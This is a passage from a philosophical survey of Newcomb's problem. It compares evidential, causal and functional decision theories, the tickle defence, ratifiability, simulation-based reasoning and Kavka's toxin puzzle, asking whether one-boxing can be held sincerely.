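A causal decision theorist may grant that all this is consistent and still ask why anyone would let evidence override causation. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, turns the question back on the causal theorist with a bet on a fair coin. A bet on heads pays $100 if it lands heads, a bet on tails pays $50 if it lands tails, and losing costs nothing. A completely reliable informant then tells you that the coin, though fair, lands tails about 99% of the time when you bet on it.

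| | Value using the coin's chances | Value using the informant's evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on heads | $50 | $1 |
| Bet on tails | $25 | $49.50 |

Most people would bet on tails. David Lewis, a committed two-boxer, held that someone with evidence of this sort should let it override what she knows about the chances. Price asks why evidence may override chance but not causation. (Lewis set such cases aside when he formulated his causal decision theory, and said he had no firm views about them.)

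Price recognizes that a two-boxer might distinguish the two cases by what would have happened under the other choice. A person who bets on tails and wins would not have won more by betting on heads, whereas a one-boxer who finds a million would have had another $1,000 if she had taken both boxes. Price asks why what would have happened should guide a choice when it conflicts with the evidence. Since Lewis himself thought the debate was a standoff, Price concludes that two-boxers have no independent justification to offer. But a standoff also means that one-boxers have failed to persuade two-boxers that evidence should come first.

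Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, make this point with an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it never contains a bill. He keeps this up for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!". This turns the example into a Newcomb problem, because the letter is already in the envelope and staying silent saves him tuppence whether or not it is a bill. Dummett thought it would be rational to go on saying the word.

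A causal decision theorist has to say whether "Click!" causes the absence of bills. If she says it doesn't, because causes can't come later than their effects, Price and Liu ask why a rule about the order of events should decide whether a strategy that keeps working is rational. She might instead count something as a cause only if it would be rational to use it as a means. But then she has to settle whether saying "Click!" is rational before she can decide whether it is a cause, so she can't appeal to causation to show that saying it is irrational.

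Price thinks a one-boxer can either broaden the word "cause" so that her choice does cause the prediction, or keep its ordinary meaning and say that the rule of choosing by an act's effects has exceptions. He regards the difference as largely terminological, and in the classic problem he recommends taking one box on either description. But only a one-boxer who keeps the ordinary meaning still accepts that nothing she does now can affect what is in the box.

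### The tickle defence

Evidential decision theory has long faced an objection about smoking. In the imagined case, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and a tendency to smoke. Smoking would then be bad news, because smokers are more likely to have the gene. An evidential decision theorist therefore seems to have to give up a harmless pleasure, even though giving it up can't change her genes.

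The "tickle defence" is an attempt to show that she doesn't have to. Several philosophers thought of it independently, and Ellery Eells developed it in most detail in the early 1980s. It runs as follows:

1. The gene makes people smoke only by giving them a craving, the "tickle".
2. The agent can tell whether she has the craving.
3. Among people with the same craving, those who smoke are no more likely to have the gene than those who don't.
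4. So once she has taken her craving into account, smoking tells her nothing more about her genes, and she may as well enjoy it.

Eells generalised this from cravings to all motives. If a hidden factor can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires, and she knows what those are, her choice won't be further evidence of the factor.

In Newcomb's problem, this reasoning favours two boxes. Suppose the predictor detects whether people are inclined to leave the thousand or to take it, and fills the box for everyone inclined to leave it. People act on their inclination 99% of the time. For 1,000 people, half with each inclination, the results are:

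| Inclination | Number who one-box | Number who two-box | Box B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To leave the thousand | 495 | 5 | Full |
| To take the thousand | 5 | 495 | Empty |

The predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, so an evidential decision theorist who knows only this will one-box. If she also knows that she is inclined to leave the thousand, the first row applies to her, where the box is full for both the 495 who one-box and the 5 who two-box. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,001,000 to her, and taking one is worth $1,000,000. If she knows instead that she is inclined to take the thousand, taking both is worth $1,000 and taking one is worth nothing. In either case, the same evidential rule now favours taking both.

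If every predictor worked like this, the sincere one-boxer would hold her belief only because she didn't know her own motives. The belief could still be reasonable given what she knew, but introspection would lead her to give it up.

Philosophers disagree about how much self-knowledge the defence can require. Lewis granted that a Newcomb problem can't arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but said that decision theory should also advise people who fall short of it. Ahmed likewise doubts that people always know what moves them, since subconscious desires can motivate them too. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez answers, in an essay Coelho discusses, that an agent doesn't face Newcomb's problem unless she can work out both recommendations for herself. To do that, she must know her own probabilities and preferences, and Bermúdez thinks this is all the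 self-knowledge the defence needs.

That answer works better for smoking than for the boxes. A craving for cigarettes shows up in how much the agent values smoking. But in Newcomb's problem everyone prefers more money to less, and one-boxers and two-boxers can agree on the payoffs. A predictor must be picking up on something else, such as how persuasive a person will find the dominance argument in the final minute. The chooser could know all her preferences and still not know how persuasive she will find it.

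It also matters what kind of predictor she faces. Price suggests a test in which a random device assigns each person to take one box or both. If the people assigned one box still tended to get rich, motives could not explain the correlation, because the device would have determined their choices. He says the correlation would disappear in the smoking case. It would also disappear with a predictor who sorts people by upbringing and education, like Neal's. It would apparently survive with Leslie's predictor, who was right even about choices made as randomly as the chooser could manage. So Price recommends one-boxing when the predictor is close to supernatural and two-boxing in more realistic cases, and he thinks an evidential decision theorist who reasons well will agree in both cases.

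### Jeffrey's changes of mind

Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) gave evidential decision theory its standard form, also wanted to avoid the theory's awkward verdicts without bringing in causes. He proposed that an option must also be *ratifiable*, meaning that the agent would still prefer it on learning that she had finally decided on it. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, traces this requirement to the 1983 edition of Jeffrey's book.

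To apply this, Jeffrey separates deciding from acting. A person might decide on one box and then, through a slip of the hand, take both. Suppose that the prediction reliably matches the decision, and that a slip gives no further evidence about the prediction. If she has decided on one box, she is confident that B is full whichever act follows, so taking both is worth $1,000 more and she would prefer to do that. If she has decided on both boxes, taking both is again worth $1,000 more, so she still prefers what she decided. Two-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable decision.

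The result changes if the predictor can foresee slips too. Then, even after deciding on one box, she should treat taking both as a sign that B is empty. The usual evidential calculation applies again, so one-boxing is ratifiable. Two-boxing no longer is, because a slip towards one box would now be a sign that B is full. The ratifiability requirement therefore favours two-boxing only if her act would give no evidence about B beyond what her decision already gives. This condition is similar to the one behind the tickle defence, but it concerns knowledge of one's final decision rather than of one's motives.

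In some cases neither option is ratifiable, because whichever one the agent decides on, she will wish she were taking the other. Noonan's *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option* discusses such a case, from the philosopher Andy Egan. The opaque box certainly holds a million dollars, along with a firebomb. If the predictor expected the agent to take both boxes, he has rigged the other box so that opening it sets off the bomb and burns the million. An agent who decides on one box can be confident that the other box is not rigged, so she would gain by taking both. If she decides on both, she can be confident that it is rigged, so she would do better to take only the opaque box.

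Jeffrey later lost confidence in ratifiability. Towards the end of his life he argued instead that Newcomb problems aren't free choices at all, because the people in them know too much about their own actions. His aim of doing without causal notions stayed the same throughout. On the original theory one-boxing was rational, on the 1983 theory it usually wasn't, and on the late view the problem offered no real decision to be rational about. James Joyce's reply, which Price reports, is that an agent's beliefs about her own free acts help to make themselves true, so the earlier evidence can't tie her hands. (Whether people can predict their own acts while still deliberating is a dispute of its own.)

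### Learning that one is a committed one-boxer

In *An instability in Newcomb one-boxing*, Pruss (2025) argues that discovering you are firmly committed to one-boxing undermines that commitment, while discovering you are firmly committed to two-boxing doesn't. The argument doesn't rely on cravings or slips of the hand. Suppose the predictor is very accurate but fallible, and you know that you have the character of a one-boxer. You can infer that the predictor expected you to one-box, and so that there is money in both boxes. Pruss says that you should obviously take both. You may also predict that you won't, but people often foresee that they will fail to do the rational thing. If you know instead that you have the character of a two-boxer, you can infer that box B is empty, and you still have reason to take both boxes.

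If Pruss is right, a one-boxer who knows herself well will still expect to one-box but will stop believing that she ought to. Pruss is less troubled that two-boxers may wish they had different principles, because a madman could make people regret holding any correct principle by torturing everyone who held it.

Pruss regards his reasoning as uncontroversial, but it depends on what the agent knows. Suppose she is 99% sure that she will one-box, and the predictor is 99% accurate about whatever people do, including when they act out of character. Her confidence that the box is full is

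0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802

She is 98% sure that there is a million dollars in front of her. Yet if she supposes that she takes both boxes, her confidence falls to 1%, because the predictor would probably have foreseen that too. By the evidential calculation, she should still take one box. For Pruss's conclusion to follow, her knowledge that the box is full has to hold even when she supposes that she takes both. It would hold if she knew that the predictor looked only at her character, or if the boxes were transparent, a case to which Pruss compares his own.

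### The two-boxer who has made up his mind

Harold Noonan, who also wrote *Two-boxing is irrational* (2015), argues that the problem lies with the committed two-boxer, who has decided to take both boxes and believes he will, but hasn't yet done it. Noonan asks what this man's aim could be. It can't be to get the most money, because he has believed all along that he will get more if he one-boxes. Nor can it be to get at least $1,000, since he thinks one-boxing would very probably achieve that too. He can only say that he wants more than he *would* get by one-boxing.

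Noonan thinks an aim of that sort justifies an act only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it produces another aim that the agent can state without a "would" and that the act fulfils. He imagines a businessman obsessed with making more than his rival would have made in his place. The businessman can make $900,000 easily, $2 million honestly but with effort, or $3 million dishonestly, and he believes the rival would have made $1 million. Given that belief, his obsession produces the plain aim of making more than $1 million, which rules out the easy deal but gives him no reason to choose one of the other two over the other.

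Once he has decided, the two-boxer believes that box B is empty, so he thinks he would get nothing by one-boxing. This gives him the plain aim of getting more than nothing. But according to Noonan, he still can't deny that he will get more than nothing if he one-boxes, since all his evidence about one-boxers indicates that they get a million. His aim therefore gives him no reason to prefer two boxes.

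Noonan says the man's decision didn't change that evidence. The probability of a million *given* one-boxing is the probability of both together divided by the probability of one-boxing. Once the man is certain that he won't one-box, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined rather than low. If he keeps even a slight doubt about what he will do, the conditional probability stays as high as before.

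This requires much less self-knowledge than Pruss's account does. The man needs to know what he has just decided, which most people know, but not his character or what the predictor examined. The weak point is the rule about aims. A two-boxer can say that he believes the opaque box is empty and wants $1,000 instead of nothing, which is an easy aim to understand. Noonan would answer that "instead of nothing" reintroduces the "would". But a two-boxer thinks that choosing consists of comparing what he would get from each option, so he has little reason to accept a rule that requires anything more. An undefined probability doesn't help Noonan much either. The man can't then say that one-boxing will probably get him nothing, but he also has no current ground for saying that it will get him a million.

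## The functional view: a different account of what depends on the choice

Pruss and Noonan disagree about which chooser has a problem, but both treat the choice as a single act made after the predictor has left. Functional decision theorists think this is a mistake. They hold that the agent determines what her decision procedure outputs, and that a predictor who modelled the procedure worked out the same output in advance. If they are right, someone with ordinary beliefs about causes can sincerely one-box, and can keep doing so however well she knows herself. Critics doubt that the prediction really depends on what her procedure outputs.

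### Calculators and termites

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the globe are both working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 too, though she may have misread it or a cosmic ray may have upset the circuits. This would be true even if the calculators had no shared history, for instance if humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently and built working calculators at opposite ends of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function.

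Two things can match by coincidence without any subjunctive dependence between them. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo one would still be pink if the Parisian owner had bought a green one. Causal dependence counts as a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe who copies down whatever the Paris calculator displays would have written something else if the calculator had displayed something else.

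A causal decision theorist compares her options by imagining a different act and its effects while holding everything else fixed. A functional decision theorist instead imagines a different output of her decision procedure, along with whatever subjunctively depends on it. The prediction in Newcomb's problem depends on that output, provided the predictor modelled her reasoning, so she takes one box. She smokes in the smoking case because whether she has the gene doesn't depend on any model of her reasoning. Gibbard and Harper thought no rational agent could consistently make both choices.

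An evidential decision theorist who uses the tickle defence can smoke too, so Yudkowsky and Soares offer a case where self-knowledge doesn't help. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and then sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these things is the case:

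- The house is sound and she will pay.
- The house is infested and she won't pay.

An evidential decision theorist who receives the letter pays, because paying would show that her house is sound. This makes her easy to exploit, and the money does nothing about termites. A functional decision theorist refuses, because she thinks that whether she gets the letter depends on how she would respond to it, but that whether she has termites doesn't. So when she one-boxes, she isn't simply choosing whatever would be good news.

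The functional decision theorist also has an answer to Pruss, who argued that a one-boxer who knows her own character should expect a full box and take both. She may be almost certain that she will one-box, and therefore about 99% sure that the million is there. However sure she is, she still thinks that if she took both boxes, her procedure would have had to give a different output, so the predictor would have foreseen it and box B would probably be empty. An evidential one-boxer needs her act to be new evidence about the box, and if she knows herself well enough, it may not be. The functional decision theorist doesn't use her act as evidence, so she can learn all about her motives and still one-box.

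The dominance argument doesn't persuade her either. It varies her action while holding fixed what the predictor foresaw, and so what her procedure outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. Their own version of dominance holds fixed the match between procedure and prediction, and under it two-boxing loses. They admit that dominance can be defined to suit any theory in this way, so the argument can't settle which theory is right.

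### Predictors who run no copy

All of this assumes that the predictor models the agent's reasoning. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill points out that a predictor need not do this. If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, she might only ask people where they are from. Or she might paint the transparent box the agent's favourite colour and expect the agent to find it irresistible. Since a predictor need only be slightly better than chance to create a Newcomb problem, MacAskill thinks most possible predictors are of this kind. A functional decision theorist would then seem to face a mere correlation, like the one between smoking and the gene, and should take both boxes.

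The one-boxer could agree. That would put her close to Price, who recommends one-boxing only when the predictor is nearly supernatural. MacAskill replies that the theory would lose much of its appeal, because people who feel drawn to one box don't usually ask first whether the predictor ran a simulation. This is a fair complaint about the theory's motivation, but it doesn't show that the one-boxer is insincere. She now holds a more specific belief, that one-boxing is rational against predictors who model her reasoning.

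It may not change her choice much, either. Suppose she doesn't know how the predictor works. Let *m* be her credence that the predictor modelled her reasoning with 99% accuracy, and suppose that otherwise the prediction doesn't depend on her procedure at all. One-boxing gains her $979,000 in the first case and costs her $1,000 in the second, so she should one-box if

*m* × $979,000 > (1 − *m*) × $1,000

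This is true whenever *m* is above about 0.1%. She has to be nearly certain that the predictor is of the wrong kind before she takes the thousand.

MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between predictors and other processes. Imagine a physical process that makes people one-boxers and also, by a separate route, puts money in their boxes. This is like the gene, so the functional decision theorist two-boxes. Now suppose instead that somebody looks at the process, sees that it will make a person one-box, and fills that person's box. This somebody is a predictor, so the functional decision theorist one-boxes. Between these cases are others in which the go-between understands less and less of what they are doing, and somewhere along the series a tiny change must reverse the theory's verdict. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it,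 which suggests a gradual scale, but they give no way to measure the dependence.

A more basic worry is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical system is running. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and none when ours does. If the sign means what it means here, the calculator works out the answer and then flips its sign. But if people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, it does the same thing as ours. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machinery decides between these descriptions. If so, whether the predictor ran the agent's procedure depends on how somebody interprets the predictor's methods, and so does whether to one-box. A looser standard for running the same algorithm could count too many systems. Part of the US economy might happen to share the structure of the agent's reasoning, and she would then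 have to imagine the economy changing along with her decision.

This objection matters for sincerity because a person can't have a true belief about a dependence if there is no fact about whether it holds. A functional decision theorist could reply that the two algorithms don't need to be identical, as long as the prediction varies with her output in some equally systematic way. Under either description of the foreign calculator, for example, anyone who has seen our display can work out what the foreign one will show. But many statistical regularities are just as systematic, and she wants to ignore those. To distinguish them from the dependence she cares about, she needs an account of what *would* change if her output were different. MacAskill calls the theory "a promissory note" because it doesn't yet include one.

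### Supposing something without believing it

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a functional decision theorist's reasoning in a way that makes it less clear than it may seem that she is only acting as if her choice controlled the prediction. She has a model of the world, which contains her beliefs. For each option, she uses the model to build a hypothetical, a picture of how the world might look if she chose that option, and she picks the option with the best hypothetical. Yudkowsky and Soares write that hypotheticals "are not themselves beliefs" and compare them to notes on scratch paper.

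Their functional decision theorist, Fiona, is 99% sure that box B is full, but when she considers taking both boxes, she pictures it empty. She doesn't believe that picture, just as a driver who imagines a crash and decides not to overtake on a bend doesn't believe he has crashed. She isn't accepting it in Cohen's or Bratman's sense either, because she compares two incompatible pictures and relies on neither as a premise. She does rely on the claim that the contents of the box vary with the output of her procedure, and she can believe that sincerely.

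The contrast is starkest when the boxes are transparent. Fiona can see the million, but when she considers taking both boxes, she pictures a situation in which the million would probably not have been there, so she leaves the thousand. The same reasoning lies behind the theory's verdict in MacAskill's Bomb case. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Fiona's choice looks strange, but she has no false belief about what is in front of her.

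Somebody else could use the same pictures without sharing Fiona's beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to take a position on what an agent "really" can or cannot do. They claim only that an agent who wants as much utility as possible should weigh imaginary worlds in which her procedure has different outputs. A causal decision theorist might agree that this is a profitable habit to have before the predictor arrives, and still think that leaving the thousand is a mistake. If she adopted the habit, she would be acting as if FDT were true. Fiona is not just acting as if it were true, because she thinks this is how rational agents choose.

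Yudkowsky and Soares consider the charge that Fiona is deluded because she acts as though she could control her own past and the outputs of abstract mathematical functions. They reply that if she understands physics, she knows that no signal travels from her choice back to the predictor. They then argue that causal decision theorists are in the same position. In a deterministic world, an agent can perform only one act, but a causal decision theorist still imagines performing several and picks the best. Fiona does the same with a function's outputs, although the function can have only one output for a given input. They conclude that any principled objection to her "controlling" the output would apply equally to the causal decision theorist "controlling" the act.

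This is a good answer to the charge of false belief, since people can consider an option without believing it will happen. It is less convincing as a claim that the two theorists are on a par. Even in a deterministic world, a different act is possible, and would have happened if the past had been suitably different. But the same function can't give a different output for the same input, any more than 6288 + 1048 can equal 3159. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post based on his referee report on the paper, Wolfgang Schwarz denies that causal decision theorists imagine anything impossible. He says that when they ask what would happen if you took one box, they picture a situation in which your decision function does output one-boxing.

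Impossible suppositions are hard to reason with. To prove that there is no largest prime number, mathematicians can suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. Schwarz points out that if we reason this way about a function's output, everything follows from a false supposition. If FDT recommended two-boxing, it would follow that box B is empty, that it holds a million dollars, and that it contains a round square. MacAskill worries that a world where one piece of arithmetic is false would have such different laws of nature that it might contain no atoms, and therefore no boxes.

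Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people manage this kind of reasoning in practice. Mathematicians comfortably discuss what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. But a mathematician doesn't know whether the conjecture is true, while Fiona can be almost certain of her own output and still has to suppose that it is different. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of how to do this, and say that working out what depends on what is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

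Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares don't use a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses this option here." This supposes nothing impossible, and a good predictor would presumably have noticed if the agent had been of a different kind. It would also avoid an odd result. Because Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent suppose that FDT itself gives a different output, she has to imagine everyone else who follows FDT changing too. Schwarz describes a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows that they would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would prefer a miserable existence to none. So by the theory's standard he should have children, although he already exists and nothing he does now could change that. Schwarz's supposition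 would make Fiona's position easier to believe, though he thinks she is wrong to leave the thousand.

### Death in Damascus

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a causal decision theorist ends up with a worse conflict between what he believes and how he chooses. Their example adapts a story that Gibbard and Harper popularized among decision theorists. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death works from an appointment book that already contains a perfect prediction of where the man will be. The man can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and he values survival at $1,000,000.

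Fiona would stay. She expects to die wherever she goes, so she may as well save the $1,000. Carl, a causal decision theorist, has more trouble deciding. If he expects to stay, he thinks Death will be in Damascus, so he would do better in Aleppo. Once he plans to go to Aleppo, he thinks Death will be there, so he would do better to stay. Suppose he stops going back and forth when he is 60% confident that the book says Damascus.

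Someone now offers to sell Carl a coin for $1. The coin is truly random, so not even Death can predict how it will land, and if Carl flips it to choose the city, he has a 50% chance of surviving.

| Option | Carl's chance of survival if he does this, by his own beliefs | Chance he uses to make the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in Damascus | 0% | 40% |
| Flee to Aleppo | 0% | 60% |
| Buy the coin and follow it | 50% | 50% |

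Carl turns down the coin, flees to Aleppo and dies. A different initial level of confidence wouldn't have saved him. He calculates the value of following the coin as the average of the values of staying and fleeing, minus a dollar, and an average can't be higher than the better of the two. So he never buys the coin, even though he is certain he will die without it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "wildly irrational", and Ahmed has made a similar argument.

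Schwarz says that most causal decision theorists wouldn't agree that their theory goes wrong here. Death has already written the appointment in the book, and whichever city it names, Carl would survive if he went to the other. Carl thinks Aleppo is more likely to be the safe one, so he is acting on a belief about what *would* happen. But he has to set aside his belief that if he goes to Aleppo, he will die there.

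A two-boxer makes the same choice between beliefs. He acts on the belief that he would be $1,000 poorer if he left the second box, and sets aside the belief that if he leaves it he will probably be rich. If he thinks this is the right way to choose, the coin is an uncomfortable consequence of his view but doesn't refute it. But the coin makes it harder for him to accuse Fiona of basing her decisions on situations she doesn't believe in, because when Carl imagines surviving in Aleppo, he is imagining that a perfect predictor has made a mistake.

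### Putting the decision into the causal picture

In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn tries to justify one-boxing using only ordinary causes. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but came to think it was "self-pitying" to complain that the predictor rewards irrationality.

In the usual causal diagram of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the act to the money and another from the prediction to the money, with none between the act and the prediction. Spohn adds the agent's decision, meaning the whole state of belief, desire and intention that causes the act. The rational choice then depends on what the predictor responds to. In Eells's tickle defence, the predictor responds to a hidden factor that also shapes the decision, and two-boxing is rational. Spohn suggests that the predictor may instead respond to the decision, which would then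 cause both the act and the prediction. In that case, the agent should decide on one box because this decision causes the predictor to fill it.

He compares this with a variant of the smoking story in which the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, whether or not the person smokes. A rational person who knew this would not have the desire, and so would not smoke.

Spohn regards his view as a form of CDT, because every arrow in the fuller diagram stands for an ordinary cause. If one removes the decision from the diagram, he says, one has to draw an arrow from the act to the prediction, even though the prediction came first. He calls this a "shadow arrow". It means that the act and the prediction came from the same decision, not that the act affected the past.

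A two-boxer can accept the fuller diagram and still object to the shadow arrow. Once the decision has influenced the predictor, the act has no further effect on the box, so the two-boxer sees no reason not to take the thousand as well. Spohn answers that really being decided includes intending to stick to the decision, so someone who expects to decide again in front of the boxes hasn't yet decided. Spohn therefore assesses the decision and the act together, whereas Parfit and MacAskill assess them separately. The causal diagram doesn't show that he is right to do so, and a two-boxer will say he has shown only that being decided early is advantageous.

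Timing is also a problem, and Spohn admits it may be the weak part of his account. People in Newcomb's problem seem to make up their minds in front of the boxes, when it is too late to influence the predictor. He suggests that they may have been committed all along and discover this by deliberating. People have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa, and he thinks they have unexamined commitments too. This may well be true of some people, but if someone really was undecided until she saw the boxes, the predictor had no decision to detect.

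Anyone who fits his description can easily be sincere. She believes that nothing she does now can affect the box, and that the decision she had already made helped to fill it.

### Wondering whether one is the simulation

A causal decision theorist can also one-box if she is unsure whether she is the real chooser or a simulation. Neal relied on this when he made an exception for near-perfect predictors, who might have to run a conscious simulation of the chooser. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies how far the idea extends.

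At even odds of being the simulation, Neal's calculation put one-boxing ahead by $499,500. More generally, if *s* is the agent's credence that she is the simulation, the expected gain from one-boxing is

*s* × $1,000,000 − (1 − *s*) × $1,000

This is above zero whenever *s* is more than 1 in 1,001, so she can think it very unlikely that she is the simulation and still one-box. But she has to care about the real person's money, because a simulation that wanted only its own wealth would gain nothing by getting somebody else's box filled.

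Cooper and colleagues point out that an agent who reasons in this way thinks she can influence either the real choice or the prediction, but not both, and she doesn't know which. Fiona instead thinks that the output of her procedure settles both.

The predictor needn't be perfect. Cooper and colleagues describe one who tosses a coin and is right 75% of the time. On heads, she fills the box at random. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. Philosophers disagree about what the agent should then believe, because there are two choosers on tails and only one on heads. "Halfers" give heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each, which leaves a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. "Thirders" count the real chooser on heads, the real chooser on tails and the simulation as equally likely, which makes it 1/3. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff by $249,250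 on the first view and by about $332,667 on the second, so in this case the dispute doesn't affect the choice.

If the predictor runs no simulation at all, the argument requires the agent to believe something much odder. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she should perhaps still think she might be an entity in the predictor's mind because, in their view, anything certain to act exactly as she does should count as a copy of her. But if the predictor has only written down "Scottish", the agent may find it useful to calculate as if she might be that note, but would struggle to believe it.

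Much of the paper is about which beliefs would make CDT agree with the policy that an agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. The answers show what a causal decision theorist would have to believe about where she is, but not whether she has good reason to believe it. Even with those beliefs, she may not choose the best policy. In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must choose whether to stay silent or testify against the other. Theodora has to choose twice, with a drug to stop her remembering the first time, and her silence counts only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea thinks that Theodora's choices depend on her own as if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea before each choice and usually did what the majority did.

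That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so she gives herself a 6/7 chance of being simulated. CDT then permits any of three policies if she already expects to follow it: always testifying, staying silent with a probability of about 36%, or staying silent with a probability of about 88%. The 88% policy is the best one available to her, and the 36% policy is the worst. Believing that she may be a simulation lets her choose the best policy sincerely, but doesn't let her rule out the worst.

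Cooper and colleagues also prove that the approach can fail completely if other people's behaviour jumps as the agent's policy changes. They construct a problem in which CDT rejects the uniquely best policy whatever the agent believes about where she is, given two modest conditions: she must give some credence to being every exact copy of herself that has a chance of existing, and none to being in a situation that has no chance of arising. Their positive results also require the others to randomise independently each time they choose, and Cooper and colleagues show that the results can fail without this assumption.

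### Whether the two sides imagine the same predictor

Since so much depends on how the predictor works, one-boxers and two-boxers may be imagining different predictors. A 2026 proposal explains the whole dispute this way. The predictor's record of success is unlike anything in ordinary life. Two-boxers assume it has some familiar explanation, such as very good psychology, and reason as they always do. One-boxers take it as evidence that they are in a world where the usual rules don't apply. On this proposal, both sides are sincere, and each is reasonable about the situation it has in mind.

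This may well be true of many people new to the puzzle, but it doesn't explain why specialists disagree. Lewis accepted the predictor's record but still took both boxes. Carl and Fiona could watch the predictor run a perfect model of each of them and still make different choices.

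## The commitment view: plans that are sincerely kept

Spohn's one-boxer makes up her mind early and intends to stick to her decision. A two-boxer will ask what reason she still has to leave the thousand once the box is full. Some philosophers answer that her plan gives her the reason. They hold that a rational person can adopt a plan because adopting it benefits her, and that it is then rational to keep the plan even if breaking it would benefit her more. She must sincerely intend to leave the thousand and believe that keeping such intentions is rational, but she doesn't need any unusual belief about what depends on her choice.

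A puzzle from 1983 tests this better than Newcomb's problem does, because the only task in it is to be sincere. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor pays anyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reason for taking it.

### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who puts a vial of toxin in front of you. Drinking it would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have that intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will reach your account hours before the time for drinking. You are free to change your mind.

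If you plan tonight to change your mind in the morning, you don't intend to drink the toxin. Your son suggests hiring a hitman to kill you if you back out, but the contract forbids outside incentives, hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. You then look for evidence that earlier winners all drank the toxin, as an evidential one-boxer might, but your nephew, a private investigator, finds that nobody has had the offer before. As midnight approaches, you are gritting your teeth and muttering that you will drink it.

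Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka’s Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the reasoning in steps, which come to this:

1. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, whatever you do then.
2. So you will have no good reason to drink the toxin, and the pain will be a good reason not to.
3. You know this tonight.
4. Nobody can intend to do something that she believes she will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
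5. So you can't form the intention, and you can't win the money.

Kavka thinks reasons for acting constrain what people can intend, just as evidence constrains what they can believe. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to *intend* to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it.

The "can't" in step 4 could mean that the intention is impossible, or only that a person can't form it rationally. The paper *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* draws this distinction, and under the weaker limit, hypnosis might still produce the intention. Kavka's contract has to forbid hypnosis, which suggests that he has the weaker limit in mind. A muddled or forgetful person might well win the million. The difficulty is for someone who is thinking clearly, which is also the kind of person who matters for Newcomb's problem.

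### Gauthier's farmers

David Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, thinks that a clear-headed person can intend to drink the toxin, because drinking it would be rational. He leads up to this with a story adapted from Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's the week after, and both would do better if they harvested together. The neighbour will help her only if he believes that she will help him in return, and he is good at spotting insincerity. But once her own crops are in, helping him would only make her worse off. She is about to sell the farm and retire to Florida, so she won't need his goodwill. If she thinks the rational thing to do is always whatever is best for her from then on, she knows that she won't help him, so she can't sincerely say that she will. They both harvest alone.

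Gauthier thinks this farmer has misunderstood her reasons. She wants her life to go as well as possible, and the best course of action she can choose as a whole is to give a sincere assurance and then honour it. She would do even better to give the assurance sincerely and then break it. That could happen, but she can't *choose* it, because an assurance she planned to break wouldn't be sincere.

He concludes that people should judge a way of deliberating by all the effects of having it, including the options it gives them, and not only by the acts it leads them to choose. A way of deliberating that lets the farmer give sincere assurances serves her aim better than one that doesn't, so it is the rational one. An act is rational if someone deliberating rationally would choose it, so it is rational for her to help her neighbour, even though she would gain by staying at home.

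Parfit would call this rational irrationality, and say that the farmer has good reason to acquire a false belief about what is rational. Gauthier replies that this treats actions too much like beliefs. A belief can be useful and still be false, because truth is a standard for beliefs that doesn't depend on how people form them. He denies that single acts have a similar standard that doesn't depend on how people deliberate. He says that on his opponents' account, but not on his, a rational person sometimes has to work around her own rationality. He doesn't accuse them of inconsistency.

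Gauthier thinks people should keep a commitment only if they expect to end up better off than if they had made no commitment. A buyer who offers $100 for an object that is worth more than that to her should still pay, even if the owner would have sold it for $50. But someone who promises to meet a friend, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview, may break the promise.

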